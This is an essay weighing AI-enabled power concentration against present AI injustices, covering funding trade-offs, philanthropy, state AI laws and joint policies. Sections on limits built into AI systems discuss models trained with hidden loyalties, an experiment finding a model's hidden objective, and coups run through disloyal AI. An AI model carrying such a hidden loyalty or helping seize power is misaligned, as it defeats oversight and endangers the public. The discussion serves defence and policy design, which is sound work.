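Engineered pandemics are the clearest tail risk that a focus on power concentration leaves out. A small sect that used AI to design a virus might kill 100 million people without gaining any power over the survivors. Misaligned AI is another, because a takeover by AI systems would leave no human group in control.

The expert survey doesn't suggest that power concentration is a much larger risk than these other risks. Saeri and colleagues report that, if nothing changes, the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 is 21% from weapons and cyberattacks, 18% from power centralization, and about 17% from misaligned AI. All three figures use the survey's low threshold for catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues also didn't ask how easily anyone could reduce each risk, so a funder can't set a budget from their ranking alone.

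The justice side, in turn, can overlook the risk of dictatorship. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* lists wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and routine discrimination in housing among the harms AI already causes. Suppose a tenant-screening system confuses an applicant with a convicted burglar and she loses the flat. The landlord has wronged her, but nobody has gained lasting control. A city could correct every such error, and every wrongful refusal in its benefits office, without making a dictatorship noticeably less likely.

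Research on AI ethics and AI safety overlaps only in places. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score 3,536 papers from the two fields on how much each engaged with the other field and combined both fields' concerns, and they checked 272 of the papers by hand. About 95% scored low on both measures. Some of these papers may have had no reason to discuss the other field, such as those on errors in an image classifier, so a low score needn't indicate hostility. Of the remaining 163 papers, 59 seriously engaged with the other field and combined its problems with those of their own. None of those 59 dealt with making AI systems robust against attack, a subject that a fifth of the disengaged papers addressed.

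The papers that engaged with the other field, or combined its concerns with their own, were more likely than the rest to discuss discrimination as a risk (42% to 50%, against 35%) but less likely to work on making systems fairer (18% to 25%, against 30%). These differences are not statistically significant once Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh correct for the number of comparisons. If the pattern is real, it would be a small example of people agreeing that something is harmful but leaving others to work on it.

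### A shared project that neither side ranks first

Suppose three projects would each cost the whole budget. Bias audits would check automated decisions for discrimination, surveillance limits would restrict what the police may collect, and hidden-loyalty audits would look for AI systems that secretly serve someone. The scores below are invented and show, from 0 to 10, how much good each project would do by each standard.

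| Project | Present justice | Reduced tail risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bias audits | 10 | 0 |
| Surveillance limits | 6 | 6 |
| Hidden-loyalty audits | 1 | 10 |

The bridging claim is right that both funders have strong reason to support surveillance limits, which are a joint measure. But if each could pay for only one project, the justice funder would choose bias audits and the tail-risk funder would choose hidden-loyalty audits.

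A government that cared about both standards might add the scores together, giving justice a weight of w and tail risk a weight of 1 − w:

- Bias audits: 10w
- Surveillance limits: 6w + 6(1 − w) = 6
- Hidden-loyalty audits: w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 9w

Surveillance limits score higher than bias audits if w, the weight on justice, is below 0.6, and higher than hidden-loyalty audits if w is above 4/9, or about 0.44. They therefore rank first only for someone who gives the two standards roughly equal weight. When w is 0.7, bias audits rank first with 7, followed by surveillance limits with 6 and hidden-loyalty audits with 3.7. When w is 0.3, hidden-loyalty audits rank first with 7.3, followed by surveillance limits with 6 and bias audits with 3. Two people could therefore each give the other's priority nearly a third of the weight and still fund different projects.

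Whether the shared project comes first depends on how well it scores. If surveillance limits scored 8 by both standards, they would come first for any weight w between about 0.22 and 0.8. If they scored 5, they would not come first at any weight. Two sides that agree about the harm will therefore agree about the budget only if a joint measure is nearly as good as each side's favourite.

### What the funders could gain from a deal

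The funders might still choose surveillance limits as a compromise. Suppose each has half the budget, and half the money buys half the result:

- Each funds its favourite: justice 5 + 0.5 = 5.5, tail risk 0 + 5 = 5
- Both fund surveillance limits: justice 3 + 3 = 6, tail risk 3 + 3 = 6

Each funder does better with the deal by its own standard, which makes the deal a moral trade. In *Moral Trade*, Ord compares such exchanges to two children swapping packed lunches because each prefers the other's. Neither funder has to change its mind about what matters, and they don't need to agree on w, because each looks at only one column of the table.

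Keeping the deal is harder. If the tail-risk funder pays for surveillance limits as promised and the justice funder quietly goes back to bias audits, the justice score rises from 6 to 8 while the tail-risk score falls to 3. Each funder does better by its own standard if it funds its favourite, whatever the other does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. *Counterfactual Trust* (2014), a blog post about moral trade, raises the question of whether the parties will do what they agreed. Our funders could reduce the problem by paying into a joint account. It would be harder to detect a funder that had wanted surveillance limits all along and pretended to prefer bias audits to win a concession from the other.

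The gains also depend on our assumptions that the scores are right, that the projects neither help nor hinder one another, that the funders are equally rich, and that returns are linear, meaning that twice the money always does twice as much good.

The weakest assumption is that returns are linear. If half the money achieved 60% of what the whole budget would, the funders would get 6.6 and 6 by acting alone, and neither would gain from the deal. Such returns are quite plausible in a new field. *New 80k problem profile* says that very few people are working to reduce the risk of extreme power concentration, so the first grants may achieve much more than later ones. But half the money for a legislative campaign may achieve nothing if it isn't enough to get the law passed, which would make pooling more attractive.

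Suppose instead that results rise with the square root of spending, so that a quarter of the money achieves half the result. The totals would then be:

- Each funds its favourite: justice 7.8, tail risk 7.1
- Both fund surveillance limits: justice 6, tail risk 6
- The funders split the whole budget evenly among all three projects: justice 9.8, tail risk 9.2

The shared project is now worth a third of the money, and putting everything into it is the worst of the three plans. People who fear the same harm may therefore do better by funding a mixture of causes than by uniting behind one.

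Unequal wealth can make the deal unacceptable to one funder even if returns are linear. A justice funder with 70% of the money would get a justice score of 7.3 by acting alone, so it would have no reason to accept the deal's score of 6. Both funders gain only if the justice funder has between 40% and about 56% of the total.

### When the stakes seem to outweigh justice

A defender of the tail-risk priority might say that w should be close to zero because so many people could live in the future. Longtermists, who think we should give significant moral weight to improving the distant future, often reason this way. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, call this the stakes-sensitivity argument. On this view, if enough is at stake, consequences largely outweigh considerations such as justice and legitimacy. Trillions of lives may depend on institutions that shape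 the long-term future, so we should judge those institutions largely by their consequences.

Some people deny that large numbers create large stakes. They may think that a serious harm to one person matters more than any number of smaller harms to others, or that creating happy people is neither good nor bad. Schmidt and Barrett set these objections aside and ask how far longtermism conflicts with the values political philosophers care about.

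Justice concerns what we owe to particular people. A city that wrongly refuses someone's disability benefit owes her the money, and it can't pay that debt by helping somebody in the year 3000. Longtermists usually appeal to a general duty to do good, which we owe to nobody in particular. Schmidt and Barrett suggest we might also have a general duty to promote justice. If pressing a button would end injustice in a faraway country, it seems we ought to press it, even if we have no special duties to the people there. But a general duty to prevent injustice has the strange implication that human extinction would fulfill it, by preventing all future injustice.

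Many political philosophers think we owe it to future people not to bring them into existence in conditions where others will violate their rights. It is harder to see how we could owe it to anyone to bring them into existence at all, since if we didn't, no one would exist to have a complaint.

This helps explain why power concentration fits the bridging claim better than extinction does. People born under an entrenched regime could say that earlier generations wronged them by letting it take hold, but extinction would leave no later generations to make that complaint.

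Schmidt and Barrett find a similar mix of conflict and agreement over freedom. They cite Nick Bostrom's suggestion that, if people could one day make a pandemic pathogen in a garage, preventing disaster might require a global surveillance state. A funder who expected this could give limits on surveillance a negative score for tail risk, and the deal in our example would collapse. But longtermists also worry about locking in mistaken values and about lasting totalitarian rule, and both are less likely in a free society.

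The economist Tyler Cowen argues that inequality is mostly irrelevant to longtermists because economic growth compounds. Schmidt and Daan Juijn disagree, partly because an elite is probably less likely to capture political institutions in a more equal society. In their argument, the fear of concentrated power gives longtermists a reason to care about inequality that growth alone would not.

The sharpest conflict is over legitimacy. According to common theories, a legitimate government needs its citizens' consent, a fair democratic procedure, or reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. Most citizens have never voted for longtermist priorities. Schmidt and Barrett discuss Ross Mittiga's argument that a state can legitimately use powers in an emergency that would be illegitimate in normal times. A longtermist might extend this argument to any threat to the distant future. But Schmidt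 and Barrett think longtermists should worry about a government that declared a permanent emergency, because it might lock in bad values or turn totalitarian.

That reply is strongest for someone who mainly fears entrenched control, because ignoring courts and voters to prevent a dictatorship would weaken the checks that make one less likely. Someone who mainly fears a pandemic could decide that preventing one justifies the loss of legitimacy.

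Schmidt and Barrett present their paper as a research agenda and call some of the evidence for convergence speculative. The evidence also concerns broad features of institutions, such as whether a state protects human rights. It could convince a longtermist to defend democracy without convincing them to pay for a bias audit.

### Who sets the priorities

So far, our two funders have decided everything between themselves. The people the city refused benefits and the people the police watch had no say. Blunt argues in *Effective Altruism, Longtermism, and the Problem of Arbitrary Power* that donors with this kind of freedom hold arbitrary power even if they use it well. This is the republican objection to the kind master, applied to philanthropy.

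The Gates Foundation spends roughly $5 billion a year, about as much as Australia spends on foreign aid. Blunt grants that it does good work and that Bill Gates warned about pandemics long before Covid-19. But he likens praising a donor who is effective because nobody constrains him to praising an efficient autocrat. Most political philosophers, he says, would not accept a Caligula in order to get a Marcus Aurelius. Effective altruism has also had a donor who used his power badly, the outspoken longtermist Sam Bankman-Fried. He ran a cryptocurrency exchange whose charitable fund had committed $160 million before the exchange collapsed and a jury convicted him of fraud.

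Blunt thinks the idea of existential risk makes uncontrolled power more dangerous, because dictators often use an emergency to justify destroying the rule of law. He also finds it ironic that longtermists worry about an AI locking in illiberal values while their own movement gives such power to people who seem to mean well.

His objection applies to both of our funders. A foundation that pays for bias audits in one city rather than another has also made a choice that residents can't overrule. It wouldn't help if the two funders agreed about everything, because as rivals they at least give people a second place to apply for money.

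*Defending Philanthropy Against Democracy* asks why giving should face more scrutiny than private spending of a similar size. If nobody needs public approval to spend $10 on a book, why should they need it to give $10 to charity? This is a good reply to anyone who thinks generosity itself requires permission. It is less convincing when a health ministry depends on a donor, because the donor gains a say in other people's vaccinations that a billionaire doesn't get by buying a yacht. Private spending that buys power over others, such as money for a super PAC, deserves the same scrutiny as a foundation.

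Another reply is that overriding democratic procedures can be justified when a mistake would be terrible. Schmidt and Barrett cite John Halstead's argument that nearly all major theories of democracy accept this. A donor might then be justified in preparing for a pandemic that voters had ignored. But somebody has to judge when the stakes are high enough, and if the donor does, Blunt's objection still applies.

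Other critics complain that effective altruists rely on individual action and neglect political institutions. Freiman (2025), in *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?*, argues that the prevailing versions of this complaint are mistaken. A donor can't easily satisfy both these critics and Blunt. *Response to Theodore M. Lechterman's Review of Private Virtues, Public Vices* describes the dilemma: philanthropists can try to influence a country's political institutions, arguably undemocratically, or they can only relieve the harm that bad institutions do.

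Power concentration makes the dilemma worse. A donor can buy mosquito nets without interfering much in a country's politics, but preventing a coup requires more interference. Working against entrenched control nearly always means trying to change laws, armies or companies. A donor who does this without any accountability is using a mild form of the power the project is supposed to prevent.

Blunt wants institutions that constrain donors, and mentions Carla Zoe Cremer's proposals for whistleblower protection and more democracy within effective altruist organisations. Our funders could go further and let the people affected choose among the three projects. But people alive today would probably favour projects that help people alive today. Future people can't vote, so setting priorities more democratically could tilt them towards the justice funder's.

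### Whether fear of future tyranny distracts from present oppression

Attention, like money, is limited, and some critics think that warnings about an AI catastrophe take up too much of it. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, in *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, fear that problems such as algorithmic bias and lost privacy look trivial beside the end of humanity. *Big bang, low bar* discusses an editorial in which *Nature* told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* raises the worry on behalf of poorer countries, quoting the charge that wealthy parties in the global North are "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering".

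Concern about concentrated power seems less open to this criticism than concern about rogue machines. Jecker and colleagues themselves would begin an ethical critique of AI with the growing power of the technology giants. A 2023 essay in Noema magazine argues that work on present problems such as mass surveillance can also reduce longer-term existential risks.

Stead and Hobbs acknowledge that repressive regimes and severe inequality already disempower many people and cause deaths, and 80,000 Hours calls today's concentration of power "a problem in its own right". But both sources then move on to something more extreme. A woman in a detention camp in Xinjiang might reasonably ask why they treat her situation only as background to somebody else's.

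*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments that tested for this distraction among 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about existential threats from AI, some about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and some about benefits, while a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was, and how much impact it would have.

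The news about existential risk raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It didn't lower their ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms, and in the first study it raised those ratings by 0.18 points. In the third study, participants in every group still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

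One result did suggest that existential news distracts people from immediate harms. In the second study, people who had read such news rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses. The larger third study found no such drop, so the second study's result was probably chance. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically make people less alert to present problems, which seems a fair reading.

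These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of a decade of conferences, grants and government summits, which influence the issues legislators have time to address. The headlines also described existential threats in general rather than a dictatorship run with AI. People might respond differently to headlines about such a dictatorship, since a story about future surveillance could easily remind them of surveillance today.

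A more basic limitation is that Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, not spending. A participant could give both bias and extinction the highest rating, but a funder has to divide a limited budget between them. A closer test would give people a fixed budget for our three projects, show some of them news about AI-backed tyranny, and see which project lost money. If surveillance limits gained at the expense of hidden-loyalty audits, people oppressed today would benefit. If they gained at the expense of bias audits, the people whom the city had refused benefits could fairly complain that fear of a future tyranny had deprived them of help, even though people under police surveillance were better off.

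## Policies that serve both aims

A joint measure has to reduce an injustice that people suffer now and lower the chance of entrenched control. Almost any good policy could qualify if speculative benefits count. Free school meals, for example, help poor children today and might make them more likely to resist authoritarian rule as adults. A stricter test is whether each effect is large enough that someone who cared only about that effect would still want the policy.

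Even a policy that passes this test may shift some of the danger from one group to another. Suppose closer oversight of AI companies cuts the chance that executives seize power from 3% to 1%, but gives officials new powers that raise the chance that they do so from 4% to 5%. The total falls only from 7% to 6%, because the added risk from officials cancels half the benefit.

A policy can also fail if the people it is meant to restrain can remove it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, propose many of the safeguards below and accept that a determined leader could remove some of them. They still expect weak safeguards to help, partly because some potential usurpers would act only if seizing power were easy. They add that nobody yet knows who will be in a position to seize power, so even powerful people have a reason to support rules that would stop their rivals. That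 reason weakens once one company or state is clearly ahead, so it would be better to pass the rules early.

### Limits on what the state may do

Limits on surveillance pass both parts of the test most easily. They protect people whom the police already watch, help keep revolt possible, and are worth having even if AI stays fairly crude.

A good law would restrict data purchases as well as ban cameras. In the United States, an agency that needs a warrant to demand someone's location history from a phone company can often buy similar records from a data broker. AI makes such purchases much more useful. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* recommends closing this loophole, setting rules for military AI, and improving oversight by Congress and the courts.

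Requiring a human to authorise lethal force would preserve the chance that somebody refuses. In 2024, several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, which Forethought thinks probably prevented something worse. But a general who approved every strike by 10,000 drones himself would meet the requirement and could still use them in a coup. The law would also have to limit how much automated force one person can command, or require several people to approve its use. Forethought also suggests geofencing weapons so that they don't work in certain places, such as the country's own capital.

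Human authorisation could also protect civilians in today's wars, but only if the person approving a strike has time to check the target. An officer with ten seconds per target will probably approve nearly every strike.

Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one company's hidden loyalty can't control everything. How well this works depends on how the systems fit together. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of having put a hidden loyalty into its systems, independently of the others:

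- One supplier: 5% chance that the whole force is disloyal
- Three suppliers whose systems act separately: 1 − 0.95^3 ≈ 14% chance that at least a third of the force is disloyal
- Three suppliers, with systems from two of them needed to approve any attack: 3 × 0.05^2 × 0.95 + 0.05^3 ≈ 0.7% chance that disloyal systems could approve one

Dividing the contract among suppliers could by itself make a coup more likely, if a disloyal minority of systems could win while the others did nothing. The suppliers' systems therefore have to check one another. They also have to be independent, and Davidson and colleagues point out that they would not be if all the suppliers had built them with the same company's AI. Even a well-designed arrangement would do very little for disadvantaged people today.

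US law had few of these limits in mid-2026. According to Forethought, a defence department directive was the only rule specifically for autonomous weapons, and the department could rescind it at any time. No specific rule covered the military's general-purpose AI systems. But Congress has to pass bills for the military and intelligence agencies every year, and adding a provision to one of those is easier than passing a separate law. The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War has also drawn legislators' attention to surveillance and autonomous weapons.

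The main weakness of all these limits is that outsiders could not see whether the executive branch obeyed them. Forethought therefore wants agencies to log all their use of AI and keep the logs as federal records. Software could flag suspicious activity to congressional committees or to a body like the court that reviews intelligence surveillance. AI agents may be easier to audit than human officials, because they leave written records that other AI systems can search.

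Logs could also help the people the benefits office wrongly refused. If the city had to record what its system did and show each claimant the relevant part, a woman could find out that the system had treated a gap in her medical records as evidence of good health. The same kind of records would help a legislator discover that a ministry had begun compiling lists of protesters. But a leader could also search the logs for officials who had resisted an order, so an independent body should control access to them.

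Forethought acknowledges that some of these rules could slow the government's adoption of AI, and that a democracy also has to survive foreign competition. That is a reasonable objection to a slow approval process for missile defense, but a weak one to requiring a warrant before the police search someone's location history.

### Limits built into AI systems

A developer can train an AI system to refuse the orders that a conscientious officer would refuse. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI systems follow the law and refuse to help anyone bypass a developer's security or insert a hidden loyalty. Government systems should also not serve partisan interests, such as helping the ruling party win an election.

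Some developers have published rules that cover part of this. The Model Spec, in which OpenAI (2025) describes how its models should behave, prohibits using them for "persecution or mass surveillance" or for "undermining human autonomy, or eroding participation in civic processes". These red lines, from the October 2025 version, don't mention coups, although a coup would erode participation in civic processes. OpenAI admits in the same document that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the rules.

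OpenAI does not train its models to obey only instructions it considers good for society. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that training them that way would put the company in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The worry is sound, because a company whose models refused everything it disapproved of could veto millions of people's plans. Rules against seizing power should therefore be narrow, and the public should be able to read them.

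A rule to follow the law is narrow enough, but it works better against some coups than others. A general who sends tanks to parliament obviously breaks the law. An elected leader who removes checks one at a time may have a legal argument for each step, and if the leader's party controls the legislature, it can change the law first. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the law is sometimes ambiguous and that inserting a hidden loyalty may not be illegal.

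Requiring everybody's AI to obey the law would also make injustice harder to fight. In 1956, Alabama prosecuted Martin Luther King under an anti-boycott law for his part in the Montgomery bus boycott. An AI assistant that refused to help with anything illegal might have refused to organise the boycotters' car pools. Forethought discusses law-following AI for governments, which avoids this problem because it restrains people in power rather than protesters.

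A model may also fail to recognize that it is helping with a coup. Someone who asks for weaknesses in a military network could be planning to repair them or to exploit them, and efforts to gain influence often look like ordinary lobbying. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to train models to refuse and also to review patterns of use across many conversations. Reviewing use afterwards is less helpful for models that control weapons, because obeying a single order could be enough to carry out a coup.

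None of this helps if the developer has trained the model to seem trustworthy while secretly serving the chief executive. Auditors looking for a hidden loyalty need to examine how the developer built the model. In an experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked separate teams to find it. A team that could only question the model failed, while teams with access to its training data succeeded. Davidson and colleagues propose giving auditors the training data, the training code and the code's change history.

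They would also make a loyalty harder to insert. Different teams would control different stages of training, and several people would review all the code. After training, the developer would store a digital fingerprint of the model in several places, so that anyone could check later whether somebody had altered it. If code review caught half of all attempts to insert a loyalty, and an audit independently caught 70% of the rest, 15% would still succeed (0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15). The figure could be much higher for a chief executive who chose the reviewers and could dismiss the auditors.

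These audits could be one of the best ways to prevent a secret seizure of power, but they do almost nothing for poor people today. The system that denied the woman benefits was probably loyal to the city but had bad records or bad instructions, so proving its loyalty would not get her the money. An audit for bias might, but that is a different investigation, even if the same people carry it out.

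Most of these limits are currently voluntary, and the companies that wrote them can change them. A US executive order requires government AI systems to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, but the president can revoke it, so it offers little protection against a president. Forethought would like Congress to refine these requirements and make them law. It also suggests that researchers at AI companies form a coalition, set red lines on certain uses, and boycott companies that cross them. Each researcher would pledge individually, which avoids antitrust problems. Employers would find the researchers hard to ignore, at least until AI can do their jobs.

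### Openness under three state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of the most capable AI models to be more open about safety. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the California law. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the other two in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

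| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 (frameworks and audits in 2028) |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Disclosure of owners | No | Yes | Yes |
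| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

None of these laws addresses power concentration itself. They share a definition of catastrophic risk, which requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have either given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

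If a general used drones run by such a model to seize parliament and they killed 200 people, the laws would probably not apply. The death toll is high enough, but the general oversaw the drones and they followed orders. A bloodless executive coup would clearly not be covered. The laws might apply if the drones had a hidden loyalty and obeyed the company's chief executive instead of the army, because they would then have evaded their user's control. Even then, the damage or casualties would have to exceed the threshold.

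California's law has two further gaps. It excludes the lawful activity of the federal government, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer. A president and an AI company could therefore write a contract that overrides part of the law. Both gaps matter because an alliance between a head of government and a leading AI company is one of the more likely routes to extreme power concentration.

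The laws could still help indirectly. Developers must explain in their frameworks how they protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that determine what a model does) from unauthorised changes by insiders and outsiders. Good protection would make it harder for an engineer or a spy to insert a hidden loyalty, but if the chief executive ordered the change, the company might treat it as authorised. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, so officials may learn something about systems that the public can't yet use. These summaries are confidential.

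New York requires a privately held developer to name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, but the threshold for a publicly traded developer is 50%. Anthropic has now listed its shares, so it may have nobody to name. Federal securities rules already require large shareholders of listed companies to identify themselves. Ownership disclosures don't show who can change a company's models.

Whistleblower protection may be the most useful part of these laws, but it is narrow. In California and Illinois, the special protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A training engineer who saw an executive insert a hidden loyalty might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report illegal conduct, but that would not help much if hidden loyalties were legal.

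Enforcement is also fairly weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California will have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier draft of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but an analysis for the California Assembly says legislators removed them to satisfy opponents. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York dropped audits and whistleblower protection from its final law.

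Illinois kept audits, but the auditors will check whether each developer follows its own framework, so a developer that promised very little could pass easily. The law firm Akerman compares this approach to securities law, which makes companies disclose information and leaves investors to judge it. The fines are also small, since $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

The three laws do little for people who suffer ordinary injustices. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes that most state AI laws concern bias, discrimination or the deception of consumers, whereas the RAISE Act concerns catastrophic harm. Members of the public cannot sue a developer for violating the RAISE Act or the Illinois law, and only the attorney general can seek fines under the California law.

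Legislators could amend these laws to serve both aims. They could define reportable incidents to include inserting a hidden loyalty into a model, or using a model for unlawful surveillance or an unlawful seizure of power. They could also protect every employee and contractor who reports one. The law would then protect an engineer who exposed a police system that illegally tracked immigrants, as well as one who exposed a plot to seize power. Covering only unlawful uses could leave a gap, since an executive coup might stay within the law until it was too late to report it.

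### Market power

Competition policy can help people now and make it harder for one company to become indispensable. In *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, Colville (2026) worries about software that acts on a person's behalf, such as by shopping, booking a doctor or choosing which news to show. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have released such agents since mid-2026. A dominant company could charge shops high commissions, steer customers towards its advertisers, or use what it knows about each person to set the highest price they would pay.

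Colville thinks the same company could gain political power, first by controlling what people read and later by controlling their access to essential services. If most people could reach their bank, their doctor and their government only through one company's agent, the company could threaten to cut off a city or a political party. A single winner isn't inevitable, but the large companies have a head start. Google's assistant draws on 29 of Google's own products, and Microsoft's draws on 18 of its own.

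The obvious remedy is to make it easy to switch agents. A law could let people take their agent's memory and settings to a rival, and require companies to give rival agents the same access to email and calendars that they give their own. In 2003, American mobile companies had to start letting customers keep their phone numbers when they switched, which removed a common reason to stay. An agent's memory is riskier to move than a phone number because it may contain medical history and bank details, so the law would also need rules about who can receive it.

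Merger control can prevent companies from buying the power they have failed to win by competing. But a common way of judging mergers could miss an important danger. Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each company's market share and adding up the results:

- Five AI developers with 20% each: 5 × 20^2 = 2,000
- After two of them merge: 40^2 + 3 × 20^2 = 2,800
- After a cloud company buys one of them instead: still 2,000

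The last deal might be the most dangerous, because a cloud company that rented chips to the developer could no longer act as a check on it. Authorities can challenge a merger between a company and its supplier, but they can't rely on this measure to decide when to do so.

Regulators would also need analysis that doesn't depend on the companies they oversee. In 80,000 Hours' fictional scenario, a president wants to block a merger that would give one company control of 60% of US AI computing. The council that oversees AI forecasts economic disaster if the merger fails, and the proposal to block it is dropped. However, the council's AI systems run on the merging company's technology. A competition authority that used models from several suppliers would have a better chance of noticing the bias.

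Davidson and colleagues point out another problem, which is that antitrust cases often take many years. If AI research accelerates sharply, a case that begins when a company is slightly ahead could end when nobody can enforce the judgement. They also note that US law allows a monopoly if the company has not behaved anti-competitively. A company could hide its size behind subsidiaries and allies.

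SB 53 makes a small attempt to widen access to computing power by creating a panel to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research and "equitable innovation". The panel has fourteen members, including three from labour organisations, and must report by January 2027. This part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it. A public cluster would be unlikely to match the computing power of the largest companies, but it could let a university test whether a benefits system discriminates or a chatbot favours its maker.

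80,000 Hours also suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States, and giving Congress and auditors access to capabilities too dangerous for the public. Access may currently be moving in the other direction. Forethought reports that an executive order gives parts of the US government privileged use of frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. If Congress and the courts have to wait, the executive branch would have better AI than the institutions meant to check its power.

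Access to AI is not the whole solution, because everyone can have it and still depend on one company that can cut it off. Companies sometimes write as if access were enough. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) presents a choice between a future in which a few hold power and one in which people share it. OpenAI (2026) likewise promises in its public policy agenda to resist the consolidation of power "in the hands of the few". The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification for OpenAI's business* observes that Altman emphasises users' access to AI and doesn't present competing providers as an alternative.

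Access and competition rules protect well against a company but poorly against a government. Consumers' ability to switch agents would not constrain an autocrat who already controls a country's AI developers. Breaking up large companies might even leave nobody strong enough to refuse a government's demands. Open-weight models spread access further than any of these rules, though they bring other dangers.

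### Ownership and income

Taxes on AI profits could compensate people who lose their jobs, and they could help people who never had a good job to lose. Suppose AI companies earn $1 trillion a year and governments take 30% of it, or $300 billion:

- Shared among 340 million Americans: about $880 each
- Shared among 8 billion people: about $38 each
- Shared among the 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day: $375 each

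For someone living on $3 a day, $375 is about a third of a year's income. The justice priority therefore strongly supports sending much of the money abroad. But the governments best able to tax AI companies answer to their own voters, and people in other countries, such as a farmer in Malawi, can't vote in their elections.

A cash payment also has limited value against entrenched control. It helps somewhat, because a person with savings can afford to refuse an order, join a strike or leave an abusive employer. It also leaves less money with people who might buy political influence. But a government that can stop the payment can punish its opponents by cutting them off.

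Alaska shows why political rights matter. Since 1982, the state has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for it, and the state's supreme court later upheld the veto. Residents were free to campaign against the cut, and two years later they elected a governor who had promised larger payments. He has not delivered everything he promised, but Alaskans, unlike the subjects of the five benevolent rulers, could at least punish the politicians responsible.

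Taxing AI companies could make entrenched control more likely, because a government that depended on those taxes would resemble the rentier states that depend on oil. One remedy, which some economists have proposed for oil states, is to pay the revenue to citizens and then tax them. The government would have to keep asking citizens for money, and they would notice how much it took. This wouldn't restore the leverage workers have, because citizens would be handing back money the government had just given them, but it would make changes to the arrangement harder to hide.

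Public ownership of AI companies might last longer than a payment that legislators have to approve every year. A public fund could hold shares, pay out the dividends and vote at shareholders' meetings. But whoever controls the fund would also gain influence over the companies. If the fund owned 30% of every AI developer, a president who could appoint and dismiss its managers could use that influence to help stage a coup. The managers should therefore answer to an independent board, with some members chosen by the opposition or by lot.

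Governments have taken a few steps toward giving citizens a share of AI profits. In August 2025 the United States acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, but the stake pays no dividend directly to citizens. Ordinary corporation taxes already apply to AI profits, though the United States has no national dividend like the one Alaska pays its residents. Public stakes in AI companies would help people in poorer countries only if their own governments or an international fund held them.

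Poorer countries might gain more security from owning some of the infrastructure. A country with its own data centre could keep its hospitals running if a foreign supplier cut it off, as long as it had models it could run itself. But data centres are expensive, and a government that bought one instead of clinics might leave poor people worse off. In a dictatorship, the data centre might mainly help the dictator.

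### The strongest joint measures

This ranking favours policies that do well on both parts of the test, restrain governments as well as companies, and would work with current AI. It omits audits for hidden loyalties because they help so few people today, although a funder who prioritises tail risks could reasonably put them first.

1. **Legal limits on AI surveillance, including the use of purchased data.** These protect people who are already under suspicion and keep it possible to organise against a ruler. Congress could enact them without waiting for new technology. People should also be able to sue, since the agencies that break the rules will rarely report themselves.

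2. **Records of government AI use, with a right of appeal.** A claimant could challenge a wrongful refusal, and a court or legislature could discover that officials were misusing the same kind of system. This ranks second because secrecy would weaken it most in the military and the intelligence agencies, where the danger is greatest.

3. **Whistleblower protection for everyone who builds or operates powerful AI.** It costs little and could expose discrimination, illegal surveillance or a hidden loyalty. It depends on people knowing about the wrongdoing, so it would become less useful as AI replaced the staff who might report it.

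4. **Rules that let people switch AI agents, and stricter control of mergers between AI developers and their suppliers.** Customers and small businesses would benefit quickly, and no company could so easily become the only route to news and services. These measures rank below the first three because they do little to restrain a government.

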